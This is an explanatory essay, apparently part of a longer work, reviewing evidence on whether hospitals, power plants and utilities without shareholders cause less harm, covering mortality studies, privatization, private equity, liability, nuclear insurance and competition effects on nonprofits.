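Hospitals offer better evidence of whether an organization hurts people than a foundation-owned firm's debts, profits and ratings do, because researchers can count deaths. They are also easier to compare, because hospitals with different kinds of owners do the same work, often in the same town. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes 4,985 general hospitals in the United States in 1999. State and local governments ran about a fifth of them. Private nonprofit and for-profit organizations ran the rest, and only the for-profit hospitals had shareholders.

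Patients are customers, so their deaths are not harm to outsiders, as poisoning a factory's neighbours would be. But patients are unusually bad at judging their care. They notice the food and the waiting room but can't tell whether a doctor should have ordered another test. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over, pays a fixed price for each kind of illness, so a hospital keeps whatever it saves on treatment. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, expected for-profit hospitals to spend on pleasant rooms and save on services such as tests and planning patients' care after they leave. If so, the harm should appear mostly in deaths weeks or months later, which are harder to blame on the hospital than deaths on the ward. The theory of hidden quality predicts fewer such cuts at hospitals without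 shareholders.

### Comparing death rates

The simplest studies compare death rates at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals after adjusting for how sick the patients were. In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled studies of this kind from the United States and concluded that patients were about 2% more likely to die at for-profit hospitals. If 10% of patients died at a nonprofit hospital, 10.2% would die at a similar for-profit one, or one more death per 500 patients. The estimate combines 14 sets of results from 12 studies (Ferguson, 2002, *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality*).

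*Comparing public and private providers* describes an overview of nine systematic reviews, which also found higher death rates at for-profit providers than at nonprofit ones. But the overview found no clear difference between government providers and either kind of private provider. Government hospitals have no shareholders either, so if having no shareholders protected patients, they should also do better than for-profit hospitals. They may show no clear advantage because they treat poorer and sicker patients, or because nonprofits do well for some other reason.

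The result also depends on how long researchers follow patients. A 2026 comparison of American heart attack patients, *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, found that 6.26% of patients at for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits. For-profit hospitals also spent about $4,300 less on that stay. Over the next 30 days, however, their patients were more likely to have an unplanned readmission. Picone and colleagues expected this pattern, although more readmissions can also mean that more of the sickest patients survived the first stay.

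A 2% gap is small enough that unmeasured differences between patients could create it or hide a larger one. For-profit companies also choose where to open hospitals, and a hospital in a growing suburb will have healthier patients than one in a declining town. Conversion studies avoid part of this problem, because a hospital stays in the same place when its owner changes.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

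Picone and colleagues identified 180 American hospitals that switched from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership between 1984 and 1995, and 148 that switched the other way. Their main analysis used 73,503 hospital admissions of people aged 65 and over who had taken part in a national survey. Before these people fell ill, interviewers had asked about their income, their memory, and whether they could wash or walk across a room without help. The researchers could therefore adjust for patients' health without relying only on hospital records, which hospitals may fill in to raise their payments.

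The researchers compared each hospital's death rate with its own rate five or more years before it switched ownership, and with the trend at hospitals that had not switched. In the last few years before a hospital became for-profit, its patients were no more likely to die than in the earlier period. One to two years after the switch, their chance of dying within a year of admission was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of about a third over the whole-sample average of 27%. The increase was gone from the third year onward. When the researchers compared hospitals in the same area instead of each hospital with itself, the increase was 12 points at first and 5 points later. Deaths did not rise at hospitals that gave up for-profit ownership.

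The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions were to hospitals that had become for-profit one to two years earlier, so the margin of error around the 9-point estimate runs from about 2 to 17 points. Deaths within 30 days rose by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Staff cuts may explain the rise in deaths. Payrolls fell sharply in the year of the switch, and by more than the number of employees, which suggests that the hospitals lost more of their skilled staff. Employment was lowest one to two years after the switch, when deaths were highest, and then partly recovered. Profits as a share of revenue ended up about 6 points higher than they had been five or more years before the switch. Picone and colleagues think that the new managers may have cut too deeply, noticed the results and relented. They also consider whether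 any change of owner temporarily disrupts a hospital. The hospitals that switched the other way are evidence against this, but they contributed only 949 admissions over the whole period.

Joynt and colleagues (2014) did a similar study of 237 hospitals that became for-profit in the 2000s and 631 that did not. According to Healthcare Dive, the converting hospitals had treated 1.8 million Medicare patients, about 700 times as many as in the earlier study. Death rates at these hospitals did not change. They followed recommended treatments about as often as the other hospitals did, and they kept admitting the same proportion of poor and minority patients. Their profit margins rose by 2.2%, compared with 0.4% at the other hospitals.

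With that many patients, the study would almost certainly have detected a 9-point increase. Either the earlier estimate was much too high, or conversions had become less drastic. There is some support for the second explanation, since the hospitals in the earlier study increased their profit margins by about three times as much. An owner who wants a modest increase in profit may be able to achieve it without cutting care.

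### When governments hand over their hospitals

Duggan and colleagues studied 258 hospitals that passed from state or local government to private control between 2000 and 2018. They compared them with 802 hospitals that stayed under government control and were at least 15 miles from any privatized hospital. According to their revised estimates, the privatizations were causing about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period, which is between three and four per hospital, or roughly one for every 850 patients admitted. They estimated that the privatizations were by then also saving local governments $694 million a year.

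A study like that of Joynt and colleagues could miss an increase that small, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Even slightly worse care can kill many people when it affects hundreds of hospitals.

In most of these cases, nobody held a personal claim on the hospital's profit before or after the change, so this is weak evidence about the effect of shareholders. Nonprofits took over 185 of the 258 hospitals (72%), and for-profit companies took over the other 73. The estimate of 920 deaths covers all 258 together.

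Privatization ended the hospitals' government backing. Before it, they spent about 4% more than they earned, and governments typically made up the difference. The new operators were supposed to make them pay their own way. Revenue per patient rose by 6%, which was enough alone to turn the loss into a small surplus, and staff per patient fell by 8%. Even a nonprofit needs enough money to stay open, so its managers are in much the same position as the manager in the earlier worked example whose funding was at risk.

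An early version of the study compared the two kinds of operator. The table gives the average change at hospitals each kind took over.

| | Nonprofit operator | For-profit operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 185 | 73 |
| All admissions | −15% | +7% |
| Admissions of Medicaid patients | −19% | −6% |
| Staff per 100 patients (7.4 before) | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Spending on staff per patient | −8% | −11% |

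Only the difference in total admissions is statistically significant, and Duggan and colleagues caution against reading much into the other differences. Still, the figures don't suggest that nonprofits were gentler. Nonprofits appear to have cut more jobs relative to the number of patients, while for-profit operators cut staff spending somewhat more.

The type of contract may have mattered more than the type of operator. In 144 cases the government kept the buildings and brought in a private organization to run the hospital, often for a fixed monthly fee. In the other 114 it sold the hospital, leased it for a long period or entered a joint venture. Operators in this second group had more control and cut about twice as many jobs per patient, although the estimate of this difference is also imprecise. For-profit companies took over 42% of the hospitals in the second group and 17% of those in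 the first, so the effects of contract type and operator type are hard to separate.

Privatization seems to have caused deaths in two ways. Deaths rose among elderly patients, which suggests that care got worse. Deaths also rose among people aged 55 to 64, particularly in low-income areas, and some of these people may have had trouble getting into a hospital. The privatized hospitals admitted 15% fewer patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. In California, Medicaid paid hospitals about 15% less for an average admission than Medicare did and 40% less than private insurers. Neighbouring hospitals did not take in the Medicaid patients that the privatized hospitals had stopped treating in favour of better-paying ones. Medicaid admissions fell by about 4% across the local area, and by 12% where a few hospitals dominated.

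People whom a hospital no longer admits are no longer its customers, so these deaths are the closest that hospital research comes to studying harm to outsiders. Nonprofit control does not seem to have prevented the withdrawal that may have caused them. Unlike a private board, with or without shareholders, a local government has to answer to the people who depend on its hospital, including those who bring in little money.

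Duggan and colleagues urge caution about their estimates because governments did not choose hospitals for privatization at random. However, the privatized hospitals had been on a similar path to the others before the change, which makes it less likely that they were already getting worse. A wider review of privatization studies reached similar conclusions, and none of the studies it covered found a clearly positive effect on patients' health (Medical Xpress, 2024). Privatized hospitals tended to make more profit, mainly by cutting staff and treating fewer patients with limited insurance. They generally had fewer cleaners per patient and higher infection rates.

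### Private equity

A private equity firm buys companies with its investors' money, usually along with a large loan that the company has to repay, and aims to sell them within several years. The hospital may already have shareholders, so such a purchase is not always a conversion. It shows what happens when owners have an unusually strong interest in short-term profit.

In 2025 Zirui Song of Harvard Medical School and colleagues compared 49 American hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar hospitals. They examined more than seven million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2009 and 2019. Emergency department deaths at the acquired hospitals rose by 7 per 10,000 visits relative to the others. HealthDay (2025) puts the increase at about 13%.

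The acquired hospitals also cut their staff. HealthDay reports that, relative to the other hospitals, their number of full-time employees fell by 11.6% and their salary spending by 16.6%. Salary spending fell by 18.2% in emergency departments and 15.9% in intensive care units. Song told Harvard Medical School that in such places "cutting staffing often means cutting the capacity to take care of people."

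Deaths in intensive care did not rise, however, although the cuts there were almost as deep. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that staff cuts explain the rise in emergency department deaths. One possible reason is that the hospitals sent their sickest patients elsewhere. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that both departments transferred more patients to other hospitals, particularly sicker ones, and that stays in intensive care became shorter. If so, some patients may have died in hospitals that private equity never owned.

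An earlier study by Song and colleagues had similarly puzzling results. Preventable complications, such as infections caught in hospital, rose by 25% after private equity firms took over, but fewer patients died during their stay. The difference in deaths had disappeared 30 days later. A physician interviewed by MDedge attributed the lower death rate to younger and healthier patients and to more transfers. That is plausible, and it would make the rise in complications more worrying, since healthier patients should have fewer of them. Changes in who gets treated can easily distort death counts, but this is probably less of a problem for the emergency results, because emergency patients have less choice of hospital.

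Defenders of private equity argue that struggling hospitals need the money, but Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* cites a 2024 study that found that the firms more often buy hospitals in good financial health. This finding weakens both the case that the hospitals needed rescuing and the argument that deaths rose because they were already failing when they changed hands. Still, the 49 acquired hospitals are a small group, and they were not assigned to buyers at random.

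The results extend beyond emergency rooms to American nursing homes. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021) used a similar before-and-after comparison and adjusted for which patients went to which homes. Private equity ownership raised the short-term death rate of Medicare patients by 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Most American nursing homes are for-profit, so many of these purchases probably replaced one set of shareholders with another.

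Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that the share of births covered by Medicaid fell by 12% at 66 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2014 and 2018. The mostly nonprofit operators in the privatization study also shifted away from Medicaid patients, so this behaviour does not require shareholders.

### Shareholders or budgets?

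The results of studies of hospitals that changed owners don't consistently depend on whether the new owner had shareholders. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 German hospitals that changed owners between 2012 and 2016, whatever kind of owner was involved, with 821 that did not. Over three years, the proportion of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.2 percentage points more at the acquired hospitals, which is about a tenth of the 12.8% average across all the hospitals.

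| Study | Hospitals that changed hands | Did the new owner or operator have shareholders? | Deaths afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picone and colleagues | 133 (United States, 1984–95) | Yes | Rose for about two years |
| Joynt and colleagues | 237 (United States, 2000s) | Yes | No change |
| Duggan and colleagues | 258 (United States, 2000–18) | In 73 cases | Rose |
| Song and colleagues | 49 (United States, 2009–19) | Yes, private equity investors | Rose in emergency departments, not in intensive care |
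| Bayindir and colleagues | 125 (Germany, 2012–16) | In some cases | Fell for heart attacks, no significant change for strokes |

Deaths are more closely related to staffing than to ownership. In the three studies where deaths rose, the new owners or operators had cut staff. In Germany, the number of nurses relative to patients rose in the year of the purchase and the year after, then returned to its earlier level. The acquired hospitals also became more likely to have a catheterization laboratory, where doctors open blocked arteries in the heart. Bayindir and colleagues think the new owners brought money for equipment that the hospitals could not have afforded alone, but the researchers had some trouble ruling out that these laboratories were already spreading faster at the acquired hospitals.

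German hospitals receive fixed prices for treatment, and their owners cannot repair a hospital's finances by charging more. On average, this did not lead to cuts, so fixed prices don't explain why American owners cut staff. What owners are required to do with the money may matter more.

A loan can force cuts even if no one intends to lower the quality of care. Suppose a hospital earns $100 million a year and spends $50 million on staff and $47 million on everything else, leaving $3 million. A buyer borrows $80 million at 8% interest and makes the hospital responsible for the debt, which adds $6.4 million a year in interest. To keep its surplus at $3 million without raising prices or cutting other spending, the hospital would have to cut staff spending by about 13%, which is close to what private equity firms did.

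A nonprofit that borrowed $80 million for a new building would owe the same interest. But it would have the building, while a loan that pays for a takeover mostly goes to the previous owners and does nothing for patients. Nonprofits also have no investors waiting for a sale. An owner who plans to sell a hospital in five years has little reason to worry about possible harm to its reputation in ten, and so is more tempted to make cuts whose effects take time to appear.

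The size of the effects also suggests that the type of shareholder matters. In the pooled comparison, deaths were about 2% higher at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits. Under private equity, they were 10% higher in nursing homes and 13% higher in emergency departments. These figures measure different patients in different ways, so the ratio between them means little. But having shareholders can't by itself explain the gap, because the for-profit hospitals and the private equity facilities all had them.

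Private equity can also endanger the hospital itself. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* compared hospitals that private equity firms sold to another private equity firm with those they sold to other for-profit companies. Both groups had shareholders throughout. Profit margins fell by 8.4 percentage points more at hospitals with a second private equity owner, because spending rose by $316 per available bed per day. The second owner was therefore not cutting costs as the first often had.

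## Do power plants and utilities without shareholders protect outsiders better?

Power plants offer the closest evidence on harm to outsiders because they can harm neighbors who have never bought their electricity, whereas most of the people a hospital can harm are its own patients. In the United States, stock companies, cities, states and federal agencies all run similar plants under the same safety and pollution laws.

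Nuclear disasters have happened under both state and shareholder ownership. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, and Tokyo Electric Power, a stock company, owned the Fukushima reactors that released radiation in 2011. Two cases are too few to show which kind of ownership is safer, so the evidence again comes from smaller failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, illegal emissions and contaminated drinking water.

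### Reactors that utilities sold

For decades, most American reactors belonged to utilities, and state regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) describes how utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

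Hausman found that all four of the study's proxies for disaster risk, including fires and workers' radiation doses, improved at the sold reactors relative to those that stayed under price regulation. The sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity, which could have given them more opportunities for accidents.

Hausman thinks competition gave owners more reason to avoid shutdowns. Suppose a reactor can produce 1,000 megawatts and the market price is $50 per megawatt-hour. Each day of an unplanned shutdown costs an independent producer $1.2 million in sales and saves it little, because reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run. A price-regulated utility has less to lose, since its prices follow its costs. Better maintenance therefore pays off more for the independent producer, and it may also make the plant safer.

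The size of the safety gain is disputed. Lei and Tsai found that the effect on emergency shutdowns was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, and Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Independent producers also bought many reactors each, and by 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. Some of the improvement may have come from companies' greater experience of running reactors, regardless of their incentives.

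Hausman's study doesn't support the idea that a stronger claim on profit makes a dangerous plant less safe, at least where accidents are expensive for the owner. But most of the sellers had shareholders too, so the study can't show how a reactor would have performed without them.

International data don't settle that question either. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors in 38 countries and found that opening electricity markets was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but small gains or none elsewhere. From 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%, but a comparison published in 1993 had found the French reactors more reliable. The French state controlled them throughout, so state ownership can't explain both results. Benson also cites a study of Indian states that moved their power plants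 into separate state-owned companies. Forced outages at their coal plants fell by 25%.

Price regulation didn't remove the pressure to cut costs. Maine Yankee, a reactor owned by ten New England utilities, had weak testing and deteriorating equipment in the 1990s. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 1997), which licenses and inspects American reactors, an assessment traced these problems partly to "economic pressure to be a low-cost energy producer" and partly to a culture in which staff didn't question enough.

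Hausman warns that the good record of the sold reactors depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner could keep a damaged plant running and collect the revenue. Owners also have less incentive to run a plant safely when it is about to close anyway, because they have few future profits to protect.

### Government-owned plants and pollution

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared government-owned and private facilities more directly. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The air rules protect outsiders, who breathe a plant's smoke whether or not they buy its power, while the water rules mostly protect customers.

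They expected government owners to do worse. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility needs politicians to approve higher prices, and voters may object. A government agency also risks less by breaking the rules, because it has few competitors and regulators are reluctant to punish it. For example, after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the effect of its Tellico Dam on an endangered species, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

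The records fit this prediction. The table compares government-owned facilities with otherwise similar private ones in the same state.

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Increase at government-owned ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-air rules, any violation during the year | 11% of plants and hospitals | 9% |
| Clean-air rules, high-priority violation during the year | 5% of plants and hospitals | 20% |
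| Drinking-water health rules | 0.15 violations a year per utility | 14% |
| Drinking-water testing and reporting rules | 0.69 violations a year per utility | 29% |

The percentages make the gap in air pollution look larger than it is, because each one amounts to about one more facility in a hundred breaking the rules in a given year. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think the wider group was too varied for a fair comparison.

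Government-owned plants and hospitals that broke clean-air rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones, but almost as likely to receive some kind of sanction. The difference in formal action against government-owned and private water utilities was small and could be due to chance. If regulators are also slower to record violations by government owners, the real gap in compliance is larger than the table shows.

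Some of the gap may arise because governments often have to serve places that no private company wants, with older equipment and poorer customers. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for local poverty, income and unemployment, but they had only a rough measure of the age of water systems and no measure of the age of power plants. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* reports that Konisky cautioned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization, which can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability.

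The study is weaker evidence about nonprofits. It counts all nongovernment hospitals as private firms, though nonprofits run most of them in the United States. A nonprofit also doesn't need voters' approval to raise its prices, and it would find it harder than a federal agency to win an exemption from Congress. But the results are evidence against the idea that a plant becomes safer for its neighbours just because nobody profits from neglecting them. Managers who can't keep the savings from skipping a filter may still lack the money or political support to install one.

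### Making owners bear more of the loss

Another approach keeps shareholders but makes them pay for more of the harm. The United States tried this with the Superfund law of 1980, which Congress passed after chemicals leaked from an old industrial dump at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. The law can make companies clean up toxic sites even after the sites close.

A 1998 Supreme Court decision weakened the Superfund law by giving parent companies more protection from liability for their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Akey and Appel found that the subsidiaries' plants then released more toxic waste. The increase came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay for a cleanup, which fits the theory that organizations take less care when they could cause more harm than their assets can cover. It was also concentrated among subsidiaries whose parents were close to financial distress or already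 faced environmental claims. These parents may have spent less on pollution control because they needed the cash.

Two other patterns suggest that the type of owner also matters. The increase was stronger at plants whose parent company was publicly traded, and it came from companies whose executives gained more when the share price became more volatile, as executives paid in stock options typically do. Nonprofits can't pay their managers in stock options, so removing equity might have reduced some of the damage. The study can't test this because every parent in the comparison had owners.

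Increasing liability seems to have the opposite effect. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examined a 2008 court ruling that made it harder for companies to escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy, which left less for their lenders. The companies' bonds fell in value and their loans became more expensive. Companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals covered by those duties then polluted less. Liability that reduces what lenders recover could also influence organizations without shareholders, because nonprofits and public utilities borrow too.

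A liable company still can't pay more than it has. Akey and Appel note that the government made Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of those claims.

### Insurance and inspection in nuclear power

The harm from a nuclear accident could be many times larger than those claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires insurance against such an accident and caps what reactor owners owe the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must now carry $500 million of private insurance, and the shared levy on reactor owners can raise up to about $166 million for each of the 95 covered reactors. Together they provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether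 to pay for anything above that.

Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion. Every American reactor owner would owe up to about $500 million per reactor, whether or not it ran the wrecked plant. Payments would be capped at $24.7 million a year per reactor, so they could take about 20 years.

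Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act say it gives victims a reliable source of money. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses almost at once, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total for claims and legal costs at about $71 million. Critics call the act's cap on liability a subsidy. The economist Heyes wrote in 2002 that the act had largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. Both sides can be right, since a system can compensate victims of a moderate accident well and still do little to prevent a large one.

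Reducing an owner's share of accident costs for installing safety equipment may speed up installation more than raising the maximum share for every owner. Dubin and Rothwell modelled an owner deciding when to install a safety system that would cut the chance of a meltdown by a tenth. The system becomes cheaper as other plants adopt it, so the owner has a reason to wait. When each owner's share of the bill for an accident was at most $5 million, the legal limit at the time, the owner did best to install the system 3.8 years after regulators required it. Raising the maximum to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.6 years. But if owners that installed the system also paid 30% less, the wait fell to less than 1.7 years.

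Congress has since raised the maximum more than thirtyfold and kept it equal for every large reactor. In 1987, private insurers could lower a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, depending on its safety record. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, less than one day's sales in the earlier example. Fear of a shutdown is probably a much stronger incentive than the cost of this insurance.

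After Three Mile Island, utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practices. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says they took this unusual step because they recognized that the actions of any one utility affect all the others. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an energy executive describes chief executives facing hard questions from their peers about safety decisions and results.

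Insurance gives these inspections some force. The NRC requires owners to insure each reactor site for at least $1.06 billion of stabilization and cleanup costs, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited provides this cover. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that this insurer is a mutual owned by the utilities and that its members must join INPO. Trout also describes a case in which a utility's managers ignored warnings and INPO took those warnings to the utility's board and the NRC. This led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

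WesCorp, the failed credit union cooperative, also belonged to its customers, but they rarely looked at how it invested their money. The members of the nuclear mutual understand reactors and share the cost of each other's accidents, so they have both the knowledge and the motive to watch each other. Observers have rated INPO as very effective, but nobody can compare its members with similar American plants outside it, because the insurance rules leave almost none.

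Peer review also needs a strong regulator behind it. In 1991 GAO examined a concern that the NRC might be treating INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own oversight. More recently, the federal government has ordered changes at the NRC as part of an effort to build more reactors, according to Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). If those changes made it easier to keep an unsafe plant running, they would weaken the incentive that Hausman thinks explains independent producers' better record.

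### Comparing the three approaches

Suppose a $10 million upgrade would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident at a plant. The accident would do $20 billion of damage to outsiders and cost the plant's owner $1 billion. The upgrade prevents an average of $20 million of harm to outsiders, so it is worth buying. The table shows how much the upgrade saves the plant on average under different arrangements.

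| Arrangement | Average saving to the plant | Would it buy the upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who can lose $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| The same, plus the shared nuclear levy | $1.2 million | No |
| Managers with no claim on profit | $1 million | Only if they value it above other uses of the money |
| Full insurance, with a fair premium that reflects the upgrade | $21 million | Yes |
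| A regulator that requires the upgrade and checks | $1 million | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |

Removing shareholders' claim on profit is the only one of these changes whose effect depends entirely on what the managers care about. The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one, and that of regulation on whether the regulator knows what to require and is willing to enforce it.

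These approaches can also interfere with each other, because penalties often work through owners' money. Konisky and Teodoro point out that a fine on a public agency falls on the public the regulator is meant to protect, and that threatening to close an essential utility is rarely realistic. The Congressional Research Service notes that civil penalties on nonprofit contractors running the Department of Energy's nuclear sites can't exceed the management fees from the contract, although their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking safety rules. An organization without shareholders may therefore need stricter inspection or personal penalties to make up for weaker fines.

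Insurance has attracted interest as a way to regulate AI developers, whose liabilities could also exceed their assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, proposes that governments require the largest developers to insure against specified catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that they own together. The rules would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owned alone, since the developer would still bear the risk. Engineers from the developers could work temporarily for the mutual, as some do in the nuclear industry. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

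Pricing would be the hardest part, because AI risks are new and change quickly, whereas nuclear insurers can study how valves and pumps fail. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could distinguish a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lacked certain protections and could base premiums on the scale of a developer's operations. Premiums based on scale might discourage developers from deploying their systems too widely, but they would not reward developers for making those systems safer.

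## Does competition make mission-driven organizations behave like the rest?

A nonprofit hospital may compete with nearby for-profit hospitals for patients, doctors and nurses. If it has to act as they do to stay open, its lack of shareholders will make little difference. Studies of ownership usually ignore this competition. Economists have tested its effect mostly on American hospitals, because for-profit companies run many of the hospitals in some cities and few in others.

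### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbours

Duggan (2002), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, studied how hospitals responded to a change in Californian payments that made treating low-income patients on Medicaid more profitable. Nonprofits with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded significantly more than nonprofits with few. Differences in how short of money the hospitals were did not explain this, so Duggan concludes that nonprofits imitate for-profit hospitals when they compete with them. An earlier version, Duggan (2000), adds that nonprofits' boards also varied by area, in a way consistent with for-profit neighbours making nonprofits more interested in profit.

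In this case treating poor patients was profitable, so these nonprofits weren't necessarily neglecting their mission. They responded more strongly to financial incentives, and whether that helps patients depends on what is profitable.

Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, studied which services hospitals choose to offer, a choice where profit and public need often conflict. They sorted 45 medical services at general hospitals in American cities from 1988 to 2005 by how profitable they were. They then compared nonprofits in markets where for-profit hospitals had a share above 15% with nonprofits in markets where that share was below 10%, adjusting for hospital size and the income, age and education of local residents. The table gives four of the results.

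| Service | Profitability | Difference in the chance that a nonprofit offers it where for-profits are common |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 percentage points |
| MRI scans | High | +5.8 points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 points |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 points |

Burn care was the only unprofitable service that nonprofit hospitals were more likely to offer in heavily for-profit markets, and that difference was not significant. Government and for-profit hospitals showed no systematic change with the ownership of other hospitals in their markets.

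Nonprofits with for-profit neighbours were more likely than other nonprofits to offer home health care and skilled nursing from about 1993 to 1997, when Medicare made both very profitable. After Medicare cut its payments, the difference disappeared or the nonprofits with for-profit neighbours withdrew faster, depending on the method. This is the best evidence against the possibility that for-profit companies choose cities where profitable services are in demand, and that nonprofits there would have offered them anyway. A fixed feature of a city can't easily explain a difference that changes with Medicare's payments.

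When Horwitz and Nichols compared each city only with itself over time, however, almost none of the results were significant. The for-profit share of a city's hospitals changes little from year to year, so this test has little variation to measure, and the evidence comes mostly from comparing different cities. *Hospital ownership and medical services* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2009), the published version, reports the same pattern, and they later found it among rural hospitals too.

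A shift of five or six percentage points moves nonprofits closer to for-profits but does not make the two identical. Horwitz had found earlier that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in the middle.

Nonprofits may bill more like for-profits when they compete with many of them. Medicare pays more for pneumonia patients recorded under a more serious diagnosis, so hospitals have a reason to exaggerate the diagnosis, or "upcode". *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner) found that between 1989 and 1996 the share of cases given the most expensive code rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit and 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit. It also found some evidence that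 nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely to upcode as for-profits. *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities* (Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski, 2016) found that nonprofit nursing facilities used the best-paid billing categories less than for-profit ones did, but both used them more in markets that for-profits dominated.

### Influence in the other direction

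Nonprofits can also change how for-profits behave. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that a larger nonprofit share of a nursing-home market raised quality at the for-profit homes and in the market overall. They used a statistical method meant to account for the possibility that nonprofits settle where care is already good.

The explanation comes from a theory Hirth had published earlier. Some families can't judge a nursing home's quality. If there are enough trustworthy nonprofits, those families can go to one, and a for-profit home that charges high prices for poor care loses its easiest customers. The for-profit homes that remain have to be good enough for families who can judge quality. Horwitz and Nichols note that, in this theory, the quality gap between nonprofit and for-profit homes can disappear where nonprofits are common enough.

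When a study finds no difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in the same town, nonprofits may have improved all the homes there, or for-profits may have made them all worse. Comparing the two forms side by side would miss both effects.

However, the theory depends on customers who can leave. People who live near a power plant can't protect themselves from an accident by switching suppliers, so competition from a careful plant gives the operator of a careless one no reason to protect them.

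### Would weaker competition restore the mission?

If competition pushes nonprofits away from their mission, nonprofits with fewer competitors should do more for the people they exist to help. Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, show how this could work. Suppose a treatment costs a hospital $100, and the hospital wants to give it free to some uninsured patients. It could charge insured patients $110 and use the surplus from ten of them to treat one uninsured patient. But a second hospital with the same aim could attract the insured patients by charging $109, and the two could keep undercutting each other until no surplus is left. If they merged, they could keep the price at $110 and pay for the free care.

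American courts have sometimes been lenient toward nonprofit hospitals because they expected these hospitals not to use market power to raise prices. In the 1990s a judge let the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, merge for this reason, although the government had made a preliminary case that the merger would reduce competition. Most later studies of nonprofit hospital mergers found that the hospitals did raise prices. Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Competition Among Hospitals*, simulated a merger that created a near monopoly in one Californian county. Predicted prices rose by up to 58%, and by almost as much if the hospitals were nonprofit.

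Capps and colleagues used data on Californian hospitals from 2001 to 2011 to study what nonprofits do with the extra money. They preferred to measure charity by how much hospital treatment uninsured patients received, because the dollar values depend on list prices that hospitals set themselves. Over the period, the reported value of charity care and unpaid bills more than tripled, while the amount of treatment grew by only 50%.

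Nonprofit hospitals facing less competition did not increase their charity care more than for-profits in the same position, and they were no more likely to add unprofitable services, such as trauma care, as competition weakened. Nonprofits had 65% of the hospital beds in the sample but provided only 55% of the treatment for uninsured patients. Government hospitals had 16% of the beds and provided about a third of that treatment.

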